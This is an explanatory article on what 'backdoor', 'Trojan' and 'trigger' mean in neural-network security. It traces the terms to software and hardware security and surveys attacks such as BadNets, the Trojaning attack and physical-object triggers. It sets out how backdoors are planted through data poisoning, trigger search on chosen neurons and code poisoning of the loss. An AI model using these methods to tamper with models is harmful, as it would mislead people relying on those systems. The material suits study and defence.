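# Trojan triggers and backdoor triggers: what the terms mean and why their use is unsettled

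## What are a backdoor, a Trojan and a trigger in a neural network?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves normally, so its users have no reason to suspect anything. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might get its signs right for months, then report a stop sign as a speed limit because somebody has put a small yellow sticker on it. The idea has changed little as research has moved from image classifiers to language models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) still describes a backdoor attack as implanting a rule that makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and behave normally on clean input.

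Many authors use "Trojan" to mean the same thing as "backdoor". *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) introduces backdoor attacks as "also known as Trojan attacks", and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts "trojan" in brackets after "backdoor". Other authors use "Trojan" more narrowly, or for something else, which makes "Trojan trigger" and "backdoor trigger" look like names for two kinds of thing. Whether they are depends on technical differences that have little to do with the names.

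### How a stop sign becomes a speed limit

A neural network that classifies images takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one or more per pixel, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its answer. It computes these scores through layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable coefficients called weights. A large network has millions of them. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on many pictures with known labels, measuring how far its answers are from those labels, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like. The rule the network learns is spread across the weights and is hard to inspect, so a buyer usually judges a network by its accuracy on pictures held back from training.

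Most later writers use an example from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), in which the attacker is a contractor who trains a network for a customer. The contractor copies some of the training photographs of stop signs, pastes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changes the label on these copies from "stop" to "speed limit", and adds them to the training data. The square is the only thing that reliably separates the altered stop signs from the ordinary ones, so the network learns to rely on it to fit both sets of labels. The network keeps the layout the customer specified, and only its weights differ from those of an honestly trained network.

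The customer tests the network on ordinary photographs and finds nothing wrong, since none of them shows a yellow square. In Gu and colleagues' experiment the tampered network scored 89.3 per cent on such pictures, against 90.0 for the honest one. With the square in place, it classified slightly over 90 per cent of stop signs as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. (An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with.)

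### One word for four things

Four things in this story need separate names, and the literature often gives them the same one.

| | In the stop-sign case | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| The tampering | Pasting squares into training photographs and changing the labels | Backdoor attack, backdooring, trojaning; data poisoning, when it works through the training data |
| The changed model | The classifier with its altered weights | Backdoored model, trojaned model, BadNet |
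| The sign in the input | The yellow square, or the Post-it note | Trigger, trojan trigger, backdoor trigger; at times just "backdoor" or "trojan" |
| The resulting behaviour | The answer "speed limit" for a stop sign | Target behaviour, target prediction, payload |

Strictly, a backdoor is the connection that tampering leaves in the model between a particular trigger and a particular answer. Even careful authors sometimes use the word for the trigger itself. Gu and colleagues define the "backdoor trigger" as a secret property of the input, but a few pages later they write that each "backdoor" is roughly the size of a Post-it note, meaning the sticker that serves as the trigger. *TABOR* (2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, uses "trojan" in the same way when it discusses the shape and colour pattern of a "trojan".

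Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, complain that papers use even basic terms such as "backdoor" and "trigger" without precise definitions, and they set out to supply some. Their list separates the trigger, the payload, the act of trojaning and the trojaned model, which is an improvement. But their entry for "trojan" first describes a vulnerability in a model and then says that a trojan consists of an input and a prediction. This confuses a weakness in the model's weights with the inputs and outputs that reveal it.

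"Attack" also has two meanings. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, classify backdoor attacks as training-time attacks, so the attack is the tampering. Hussain and colleagues use the word for the later moment when someone runs the trojaned model on an input with the trigger. Under their usage, a contractor who ships a tampered network but never shows it the trigger sticker has not carried out an attack.

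These slips matter when someone claims to have removed a backdoor. Peeling the note off the stop sign removes the trigger from one input but doesn't change the model. Training the model to ignore yellow squares does change it, but Abad and colleagues argue that the backdoor can remain, because patterns that look quite different from the original trigger may produce the same internal state and the same answer.

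### The notation, and a patch worked by hand

Papers on classifiers write the model as a function $f$, an ordinary input as $x$ and its correct label as $y$. The attacker's chosen answer is $y_t$, with $t$ for "target", and $T$ is the operation that puts the trigger into an input. The attacker then wants two things at once:

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{on ordinary inputs}, \qquad f(T(x)) = y_t \quad \text{on inputs with the trigger}.$$

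*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses $\tau$ for the operation, while Abad and colleagues use $\pi$. The equalities are idealized, because a real network gets some ordinary inputs wrong and a real trigger sometimes fails. Abad and colleagues allow for this by defining a trigger as an operation that changes the input only slightly, by some measure of distance, and yields $y_t$ with a probability close to one.

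For a sticker or a patch of pixels, $T$ has a standard form:

$$T(x) = (1-m)\,x + m\,p.$$

Here $p$ is the pattern and $m$ is the mask, which has one number for each pixel and sets where the pattern goes and how strongly it covers the original picture. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is 0, the original pixel stays unchanged, and where $m$ is 1, the pattern replaces it. *AEVA* (2021) gives the formula with a mask of zeros and ones, and *Gradient Shaping* (2023) credits the pairing of mask and pattern to Neural Cleanse, an earlier method for detecting backdoors.

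For example, four neighbouring pixels in a grey picture might have the values 120, 130, 140 and 150, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the pattern is white and the mask is 0, 0, 1, 1, the first two pixels keep their values and the last two become 255, which makes a small white patch. If the mask on the last two pixels is 0.2 instead of 1, the third becomes 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 255 = 163 and the fourth becomes 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 255 = 171. The patch is then a faint brightening that a person might miss. If the mask has the same small value everywhere, the formula gives a blended trigger, which is a faint second image laid over the whole picture.

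A fixed mask puts the patch on the same pixels in every picture. A sticker on a road sign in effect needs a new mask for each picture, because signs appear at different places and sizes. Gu and colleagues had to look up where the sign was in each training picture and scale the square to fit. The formula doesn't cover some triggers at all, such as a slight warping of the image.

The symbol $T$ also implies, less obviously, that somebody alters the input. Gu and colleagues instead used a test $\mathcal{P}(x)$ that returns 1 if the input has the trigger and 0 if it does not, so it can return 1 for a photograph that nobody has altered. Hussain and colleagues combine the two ideas in their method for making a poisoned training example, which adds the trigger only if the input does not already contain it.

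### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two figures summarise how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is, in the usual definition, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. In the form that Abbasi and colleagues give,

$$\text{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_t].$$

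Suppose, for example, that a test set has 1,000 ordinary photographs of road signs and the tampered classifier gets 920 right, so its clean accuracy is 92 per cent. If an honestly trained classifier gets 930 right, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by one percentage point, which few customers would notice. The tester then pastes the yellow square onto 200 photographs of stop signs. The classifier labels 190 of them as speed limits, 4 as warning signs and 6 as stop signs. The attack success rate is 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent. The four "warning" answers are also errors, and possibly dangerous ones, but they don't count as successes because the attacker's target label was "speed limit".

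Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide a loss in a single class. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with the yellow square, the average fell by less than a percentage point, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3 to 82.9 per cent. A customer who checked accuracy class by class might have become suspicious.

The attack success rate depends on which inputs receive the trigger. Read literally, the formula includes the whole test set, even pictures that already belong to the target class. If 300 of the invented 1,000 photographs show speed limits, a classifier that ignores the yellow square would still give an attack success rate of about 30 per cent. Leaving out the target class removes this effect. Papers also differ on the formula. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), in a version of the traffic-sign attack where any wrong answer counts as a success, uses one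 minus the ratio of accuracy with the trigger to accuracy without it. In the invented example, 6 of 200 triggered signs are still classified correctly and clean accuracy is 92 per cent, so this formula gives 1 − 0.03/0.92, or about 97 per cent.

### A proposal for telling the two triggers apart

The two terms could be given different meanings. A Trojan trigger would be something added to an input, like the sticker on the stop sign. A backdoor trigger would be anything that works wherever it appears, whether or not anyone put it there. This distinction has some appeal because the sticker and, say, the colour of a passing car seem to be different sorts of trigger.

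The trouble starts with "wherever it appears", which has at least three readings.

- **Any position.** The trigger works in the corner of the picture as well as in the middle. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe triggers that fail this test by design, for instance a patch that has an effect only at the bottom left of the object.
- **Any host input.** The trigger works on whatever picture carries it, a warning sign as much as a stop sign. Goldblum and colleagues have this in mind when they call triggers "input-agnostic".
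- **Any natural occurrence.** The trigger works when it turns up by itself in an ordinary input. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) gives green cars and cars with racing stripes as examples.

A trigger can pass one of these tests and fail another. A patch might work anywhere on a stop sign but not on a warning sign. A green car can act as a trigger without the attacker altering the image. But nobody can overlay the property of being a green car on a photograph of a stop sign, so it is a poor candidate for a trigger that works on any host.

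The two halves of the proposal are also compatible. "Added" describes how the sign got into the input, and "works wherever it appears" describes which inputs it works on. The Post-it note fits both descriptions. An attacker can stick it on, and if a council worker leaves an identical note in the same spot, the network receives the same pixels and gives the same wrong answer.

Published usage does not follow the proposal consistently. Gu and colleagues define a "backdoor trigger" as a property that an input may have, which fits the broad half well, but their examples are stickers and added pixels, which belong to the narrow half. *STRIP* (2019) deals with "trojan attacks" whose triggers work on any input, and these would be backdoor triggers on the any-host reading. The documentation of TrojAI, an American research programme on detecting such tampering, allows the trigger in a Trojan attack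 to be something that exists naturally in the world, provided it is present only when the adversary knows what they want the system to do. Hussain and colleagues use "trojan trigger" and "backdoor trigger" as synonyms that cover both new text and text already in the input.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) comes closest to the proposed distinction. It separates triggers that the attacker must apply when the model is in use, by changing the digital image or the physical scene, from features that an unmodified input can already contain. It puts both under the heading of backdoors. It uses "Trojan" for earlier attacks in which the attacker can observe and modify the model itself, so the term there concerns the attacker's access rather than the trigger's appearance.

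## Where do the two names come from, and how did the first attacks differ?

Both names come from older branches of computer security. A Trojan horse is a program that hides its purpose, such as a game that secretly copies the player's passwords. A backdoor, which older writers also call a trapdoor, is a hidden way into a system that avoids the usual checks. Because one term describes a disguise and the other a way in, both can apply to the same attack. A Trojan horse can install a backdoor, but a backdoor can also exist without one, for instance because a programmer left it in the code.

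Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, describe a software backdoor as malicious code that an attacker hides in a system to gain extra privileges by entering, for example, a particular password. The system behaves normally on all other inputs. Only the attacker knows the password, so nobody else can use the backdoor, and testers are unlikely to find it by accident. Chen and colleagues then imagine an office that replaces its badges with face recognition. If the network accepts anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a senior employee, it has a backdoor in nearly the original sense, with the glasses serving as the password.

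In lecture slides, Gebali (2024) stresses that a software Trojan arrives when the user downloads a file and runs it. People also download trained networks, and a network that hides a second function fits that description well. A tampered model can therefore be called a "backdoor" for how it behaves and a "Trojan" for how it reaches its victim.

### Triggers and payloads in chips

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni report in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that several classifications describe it by a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the change, which may be a rare combination of signals, a sequence of inputs, a drop in voltage or the ageing of the chip. The payload is the effect, such as shutting the circuit down, changing what it does or leaking a secret. Papers on neural networks also use the terms "trigger"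 and "payload". In hardware, "trigger" never implied something an attacker must put into the input, because ageing can activate a Trojan without anyone doing anything.

Some writers on hardware use "backdoor" for what a designer builds in on purpose and "Trojan" for what an outsider inserts later, typically at the factory. Tech Design Forum's trade guide *Hardware trojan attacks and countermeasures* suggests a similar distinction when it remarks that the only "trojans" shown to exist were backdoors that designers had placed deliberately.

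Polian and colleagues explain that "hardware Trojan" used to refer to tampering by foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, but now covers any malicious change during a chip's creation, including changes by a rogue in-house designer or by the design software. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* likewise includes attacks by in-house design teams among its seven scenarios.

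Hardware writers also relate the two words in other ways. Polian and colleagues treat a backdoor, which gives access to confidential data, as one purpose a Trojan can serve, and a "kill switch" as another. In the New Electronics trade article *Trojans aren't restricted to the software domain*, the Trojan opens a backdoor once it receives its trigger signal. Researchers who borrowed these words for neural networks therefore had no settled distinction to follow. Some also kept the literal hardware meaning. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018), for example, applies it to neural networks built into hardware.

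### The first neural-network Trojans

Geigel (2013) presented a proof of concept he called a neural network Trojan. It required both a compromised training set and modified code. Training encoded a malicious payload into the weights, alongside what the network learned for its ordinary task. A specific input then caused the system to interpret the encoded data as the payload. Geigel tested this with synthetic payloads and with an existing binary payload, meaning machine-readable code.

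*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes Geigel's network as one that outputs encoded malicious commands, such as the Unix command that deletes every file on a machine. "Trojan" has almost its full software meaning here, because the harm comes from a program hidden inside something that looks harmless. In most later work the payload is only a wrong answer, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

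The attacker's powers varied even within Geigel's work. His doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan* (2014), switched to methods that learn from unlabeled data and to an attacker who does not control most of the environment. The magazine article *Neural Trojan attacks and how you can help* (Towards Data Science) dates the first neural Trojan attack to 2013 but credits a set of 2017 papers with the field's growth.

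*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) took its vocabulary from chips. It considers a company that buys a ready-made network from a vendor, much as chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks. A dishonest vendor could train a face-recognition network to admit a spy as well as the legitimate staff. The paper calls the hidden function a neural Trojan, but it also uses "back door" for what the vendor adds in this example.

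They justify the name on the grounds that a circuit with a Trojan and a network with a neural Trojan both work correctly on the vast majority of inputs and misbehave only under rare conditions. Unlike buyers of a circuit, buyers of a neural network expect occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering. Buyers of a network also have no equivalent of the "golden" chip, a specimen known to be clean, to compare the product with.

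By then Gu and colleagues had published *BadNets*, which uses the term "backdoor" throughout. A few months later Chen and colleagues also presented "backdoor attacks" as a new type of attack. *BadNets* does not cite Geigel, and *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* cites both of his works but not *BadNets*. These citations suggest that two groups of researchers partly worked in parallel and each kept the word it had started with, though they don't prove that anyone was unaware of the other word.

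### How BadNets teaches a trigger

The attacker in *BadNets* is the contractor who trains the network, and may change anything about the training except the network's layout. Gu and colleagues explicitly let the contractor add false examples, alter the learning algorithm's settings or write the weights by hand, but they relied on data poisoning in their main experiments.

They explain why this should work by imagining two networks side by side. One classifies the picture as usual, the other looks only for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network's answer if the trigger is present. The contractor can't deliver that design because the customer would notice the extra parts, so training on poisoned data has to produce weights that let the original architecture do both jobs.

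A network for handwritten digits did this with very little loss of accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of them. One version of the attack aimed to make the network label every digit with the trigger as the next digit up, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked more than 99 per cent of the time, and the network's average error on clean digits was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for the network without the backdoor. The researchers also found that some filters in the first layer, which are small groups of weights that respond to a local pattern, appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger.

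The contractor can choose almost any trigger, including one that nobody will find odd. Besides the yellow square, Gu and colleagues trained road-sign networks to respond to a small picture of a bomb and to a flower. They point to this freedom of choice as an advantage over adversarial stickers, whose patterns have to exploit weaknesses already present in a network that nobody has tampered with.

### How the Trojaning attack finds its trigger

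Liu, Ma and colleagues instead assume that someone has published a trained network but not its training data, perhaps because of privacy or copyright. An attacker downloads the network, tampers with it and publishes the altered version. Their main example is a face-recognition network with 38 layers and about 15 million neurons, the computing units whose values pass from one layer to the next.

The attacker begins by choosing a shape and a place for the trigger, for instance a square or the outline of the Apple logo. The pixels inside the shape are still open. The attacker then picks a neuron in a middle layer, preferably one with strong connections to the layer before it, and searches for pixel values that excite this neuron as much as possible. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's value on an input $x$ and $v$ is the high value that the attacker wants, the search reduces the gap

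$$C(x) = \bigl(v - a(x)\bigr)^2$$

by repeating the step

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, m\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}.$$

The derivative shows how the gap changes with each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The mask $m$ is 1 inside the chosen shape and 0 elsewhere, so only pixels inside the shape can change.

The trigger pattern depends on the network's weights. As a simplified example, suppose the shape covers two pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the neuron's value is $2x_1 - 3x_2$. If both pixels start mid-grey, at 0.5, the value is −0.5. The search raises it by brightening the first pixel, which has a positive weight, and darkening the second, which has a negative weight, until the first is white, the second is black and the value is 2. In the real face network, the search raised one neuron's value from 0 to about 107, and the trigger looked like a patch of coloured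 noise in the shape the attacker had chosen.

Activating the neuron doesn't yet produce the attacker's chosen answer, and the attacker has no photographs for retraining the network, so the attacker generates images instead. For each person the network can recognize, the procedure starts from an average of many faces and adjusts the pixels until the network classifies the image as that person with high confidence. Most of these images look nothing like the person, but they can replace the missing photographs in retraining.

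The attacker then retrains the model on two copies of each manufactured picture, one unchanged with its proper label and one with the trigger and the target label. Retraining changes only the layers after the chosen neuron. It strengthens the path from that neuron to the target and weakens other paths to the target, so that the model doesn't also classify ordinary faces as the target.

The attack works much better with a neuron selected for its responsiveness than with a random one. When Liu, Ma and colleagues used a randomly picked neuron, its value didn't change, and the trigger worked on only 47.4 per cent of faces from the original data, against 91.6 per cent with the selected neuron. They also tried to let the attacker supply an arbitrary trigger, such as a company logo, by strengthening the neurons that happened to respond to it. The altered network got only 65 per cent of ordinary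 faces right, and the trigger worked on 64 per cent. They attribute this to an arbitrary logo affecting many neurons slightly and none strongly, so that the attacker has to make large changes throughout the network, which reduces its accuracy on ordinary faces.

### The two attacks side by side

| | Gu and colleagues, road signs | Liu, Ma and colleagues, faces |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has | The training data and control of the training | A finished network, without its training data |
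| Who chooses the trigger | The attacker, freely and in advance | The attacker chooses shape and place; a search of the network fills in the pixels |
| How the network learns it | Training on real pictures, with extra copies that carry the trigger and a false label | Retraining the later layers on manufactured pictures, with and without the trigger |
| Clean accuracy | 90.0 per cent in the honest network; 89.3 (square), 87.1 (bomb), 90.2 (flower) after tampering | 78.0 per cent before tampering, 75.4 after |
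| Attack success rate | 90.3 per cent (square), 94.2 (bomb), 93.7 (flower), on stop signs | 95.5 per cent on faces from the original data, 100 on faces from elsewhere |

The last row doesn't show that the Trojaning attack is stronger, because the two attacks were tested on different tasks. The road-sign network chooses among three kinds of sign and the test covers only stop signs, while the face network chooses among more than two thousand people and its trigger has to work on any face. The perfect score on faces from elsewhere is probably due partly to their belonging to people the network wasn't trained to recognize. The unmodified network misidentified one such person with a confidence of only 0.33, so the trigger had only a weak prediction to override.

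The description of the main results table gives 75.4 per cent as the clean accuracy of the untouched face network, but the paper's more detailed results show that the tampered network scored 75.4 per cent and the original scored 78.0.

The same method worked on other kinds of input. In a speech-recognition network, a short stretch of background noise caused a spoken "five" to be classified as "seven". The attack succeeded every time, while accuracy on recordings without the noise fell from 99 to 96 per cent. For a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative, the trigger was a sequence of five words in a 64-word input, and it succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time on the original data. In a driving simulator, the trigger was a roadside billboard. The error in the steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.018 without the billboard to 0.393 with it, and the car eventually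 left the road.

Both teams also tested whether the backdoor survives when a user retrains part of the network for a new task. Gu and colleagues adapted an American road-sign network to Swedish signs, and Liu, Ma and colleagues adapted an age-recognition network to recognise gender.

| Accuracy after retraining | Ordinary inputs | Inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish signs, honest network | 72.7 per cent | 70.2 per cent |
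| Swedish signs, tampered network | 74.9 per cent | 61.6 per cent |
| Gender, honest network | 76.7 per cent | 74.8 per cent |
| Gender, tampered network | 76.2 per cent | 56.0 per cent |

In both attacks, the trigger had little effect on an untampered network and a large effect on a tampered one. Most of the Trojaning attack's trigger effect therefore depends on the tampering, even though the trigger is computed from a finished network, as an adversarial example is. The two attacks use different methods but leave much the same kind of weakness in the network.

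### Trojaning as one kind of backdoor attack

In December 2017, Chen and colleagues wrote that most of the recent "Trojan attacks" assume an attacker who knows and controls the target model, and who can use that knowledge to design poisoned examples or change the model directly. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few examples to that data, perhaps as a member of the team that collects the pictures. Among about 600,000 training pictures, five poisoned ones were enough to make the network accept inputs similar to one chosen picture, and about fifty were enough for a pattern that worked on over 90 per cent of the inputs that carried it.

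Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* turned this contrast into a classification. It treats every attack that leaves a hidden task in a model as a backdoor attack, and trojaning as one way of carrying out such an attack. In "poisoning", the attacker gets false examples into the training data. In "trojaning and model replacement", the attacker either controls the training and can inspect the resulting model, or changes the model directly while it is in use.

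A further category of attack is called code poisoning. The attacker hides a few lines, perhaps through a shared software library, in the program that computes the loss during training. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. While the victim trains the network, these lines make altered copies of the inputs with false labels and include them in the loss. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model, and the stored data set stays clean.

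This classification is clearer than most uses of the two names, but earlier papers fit it badly. Geigel's neural network Trojan required a compromised data set and modified code, which would put it under poisoning, or close to the blind attack. Liu, Xie and Srivastava say that manipulated training data produces their neural Trojans, and the later *A Survey on Neural Trojans* describes mixing a few malicious samples into the training set. Much of what these papers call a Trojan is made by data poisoning.

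*BadNets* mainly describes poisoning training data, but it also includes direct manipulation of a finished model by someone who can see inside it. When the backdoor proved weaker in the Swedish network, Gu and colleagues went back to the finished American network, found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights. With a factor of 20, accuracy on Swedish signs fell from 61.6 to 45.1 per cent when the trigger was present and from 74.9 to 68.3 per cent on ordinary signs. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* cites one earlier work under data poisoning and again for the "model-poisoning or trojaning attacker".

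The last step of the Trojaning attack closely resembles poisoning, because the network trains on pictures with a trigger and a false label, as in *BadNets*. The differences are that the pictures are synthetic, the training starts from a finished network, and the trigger is one to which that network already responds. Each of these differences could occur without the others. For example, an attacker with all the original photographs could still compute the trigger from the network.

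Some attacks with "Trojan" in their names do fit the idea that a Trojan changes the model itself. *PoTrojan* (2018) adds malicious neurons to a trained network, an idea borrowed from hardware Trojans, which hide a few extra transistors among a chip's many others. *TrojanNet* hides an entire malicious network inside a harmless "transport network", a close parallel to the wooden horse. Other work uses the two names together. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024), for example, lists "backdoor Trojan" among its keywords.

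A defender needs to know who had access to what. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which show that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it. A signature would expose a tampered copy passed off as the publisher's original, but it would not help against a dishonest contractor who signs the tampered network. In Chen and colleagues' case, the victim trains the network, so a defender would look in the training data, though finding five pictures among 600,000 would be hard.

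Even simple checks were rare when Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of trained networks. Twenty-two entries had no checksum, a short code used to check whether a file has changed. Another network's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on that network mentioned the mismatch.

Both of the main attacks add a visible pattern to the input, so this history doesn't support the idea that a Trojan trigger is a sticker while a backdoor trigger is something more general. If either is more general, it is the "trojan trigger", which Liu, Ma and colleagues designed to work on any valid input. The yellow square in the main road-sign experiment makes the network mistake only stop signs for speed-limit signs.

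*Neural Trojans* is even harder to reconcile with the proposal. It requires a trigger to come from a different population than the inputs the customer bought the network to handle. The trigger is the spy's face in one example, and the triggers are printed 4s in another, where the network reads handwritten digits. The paper calls these inputs "Trojan triggers", although nothing has been added to the face or the digits.

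## Must the attacker alter the input for a trigger to be present?

The attacker doesn't have to alter the input, although many papers imply otherwise by defining a trigger through the transformation $T$. That definition excludes the spy's face in *Neural Trojans*, because nobody adds it to the input. The face does fit the test in *BadNets*, which treats the trigger as a property that an input either has, $P(x) = 1$, or lacks, $P(x) = 0$, regardless of how it got there.

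### Transformation and property

Every transformation defines a property, namely that of being one of its outputs:

$$P_T(z) = 1 \quad \text{if } z = T(x) \text{ for some input } x, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

Suppose $T$ turns the last two pixels of a four-pixel picture white. Its outputs are exactly the four-pixel pictures whose last two pixels are white. An unaltered photograph of snow may already be one of them, in which case applying $T$ would not change it.

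The reverse doesn't hold for a property such as being a photograph of a green car, which nobody can overlay on a stop sign. Strictly, a transformation could replace every input with the same photograph of a green car, and all its outputs would then have the property. But it would discard the input, so it wouldn't help an attacker who wants a particular stop sign misread.

Even where a transformation exists, its outputs may be a poor guide to what the network responds to. If the white patch is faint, with a mask of 0.2, a pixel of value $v$ becomes $0.8v + 51$. Apart from rounding, any picture whose last two pixels are at least 51 could then be an output of $T$, and that would include most daylight photographs. A network that has learned the backdoor without losing its accuracy must be responding to a narrower property, perhaps the small step in brightness at the edge of the patch. The property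 that matters is the one the network has learned, which may differ from the one the attacker intended.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* uses a yes-or-no test to mark the inputs that have the trigger and a separate function, the synthesizer, to make such inputs when the attacker needs them. The formal definition assumes that no ordinary input has a trigger that is a pixel pattern or physical object, but some ordinary inputs do have "semantic" triggers. These inputs should be rare, because the model can't give both the correct answer and the attacker's answer to the same input.

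Hussain and colleagues, who study models that read and write program code, join the two ideas in one formula. From a training example with input $x$ and output $y$, the attacker makes a poisoned example with input $x'$ and output $y'$:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \text{ already contains the trigger } t, \\ \text{add\_trigger}(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad y' = \text{add\_target}(y).$$

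Hussain and colleagues note that when the trigger is already in the input, the attacker only has to change the output that the model should learn. Suppose the trigger is a particular assert statement, a line of code that checks whether some condition holds. The attacker also has to insert that line only if the program doesn't already have it. An attacker who picks a common enough feature as the trigger may therefore never need to alter the input.

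The formula concerns training examples, but their definition of a trigger, an "attacker-determined" part of the input, also covers the model in use. The attacker determines which feature acts as the trigger, which excludes weaknesses that nobody planted, but doesn't have to be the person who puts that feature in the input.

Planting a backdoor and activating it are separate steps, and an attacker may alter inputs in only one of them. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, an attacker who uses a semantic trigger may create training examples but has no access to the inputs once the model is in use.

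### Pixels changed in a file

The transformation fits best where the attacker edits the digital picture. To activate the backdoor, the attacker then has to change the picture after the camera takes it and before the model receives it. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) consider this a rather strong assumption in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a pixel-pattern backdoor is strictly weaker than an adversarial example, because an attacker who can edit the picture at inference time could use one instead. That seems slightly too strong, because computing an adversarial example usually takes some knowledge of the model or many trial queries, while a fixed patch needs no further computation once the backdoor is in place.

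A picture of a real object can also be a digital trigger. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) attack object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They photographed their trigger, a mug, from several angles, then used a function to insert its image into training pictures at different places and sizes. The variety is meant to prepare the detector for a real mug in front of a camera, but the mug's image is still inserted digitally, just as a pasted square would be.

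### Objects placed in the scene

A sticker on a sign or a pair of sunglasses on a face changes the physical scene without editing the image file. If $w$ is the scene and $c$ is the camera, the ordinary picture is $c(w)$. The attacker still applies a transformation, $S$, but applies it to the scene, so the model receives $c(S(w))$. Nobody can compute $c(S(w))$ exactly from $c(w)$, because the sunglasses also cast shadows and the wearer moves between photographs.

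Wenger and colleagues tested this on face recognition with seven everyday objects. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, 2,670 with a trigger and 535 without. They trained three kinds of network to recognize the volunteers. In each run, a quarter of the training pictures showed people wearing one of the objects, and these pictures were all labelled as the same target person. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over runs with each volunteer as the target.

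| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 per cent | 96 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 |
| No trigger | 10 | 10 | 10 |

According to the paper's summary, every object except the earrings was above 90 per cent, but this is not true of the white tape on DenseNet. Clean accuracy stayed at 90 per cent or more with the six successful objects, but fell to 63 per cent for DenseNet with the earrings.

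The earrings failed because people wear them beside the face, and the networks relied mainly on its centre. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, their success rate on VGG16 rose from 69 to 99 per cent. When they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, the sunglasses' rate fell from 99 to 81 per cent.

An attacker needs a lot of access to poison a quarter of the training data, so Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who supplies the pictures of only 10 out of 75 people and poisons a quarter of those pictures. The sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still worked at least 97 per cent of the time, while the dots worked 85 per cent of the time and the white tape 68 per cent.

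In a further test, the attacker had no photographs of people wearing the trigger, so they pasted sunglasses or a bandana onto ordinary portraits. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated the backdoors about as well as pasted ones. The attacker therefore transformed images to plant the backdoor but used a physical object to activate it.

Other researchers have had less success moving from digital to physical triggers. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks trained on a fixed pattern become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changes, as it does in photographs. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work by Doan and colleagues that found the same weakness in attacks on object detectors, for example with traffic signs. The results may differ because Wenger and colleagues randomly shifted and rotated their training pictures, and because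 sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face, whereas a sticker on a road sign varies much more in size, angle and light.

### Combinations of ordinary objects

A trigger can also consist of things that are unremarkable on their own. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes a "composite attack" by Lin and colleagues that combines familiar objects. In one version, a program called a mixer combines a picture of an aeroplane with a picture of a car, and the model learns to label the result "bird". The resulting picture contains no foreign pattern, but somebody still has to run the mixer to make it.

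Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) used no mixer in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. They looked for objects that already appear together in ImageNet and Open Images, two large public image collections. If enough photographs show a pencil lying on a table, relabelling those photographs from "table" to "chair" makes the pencil a trigger.

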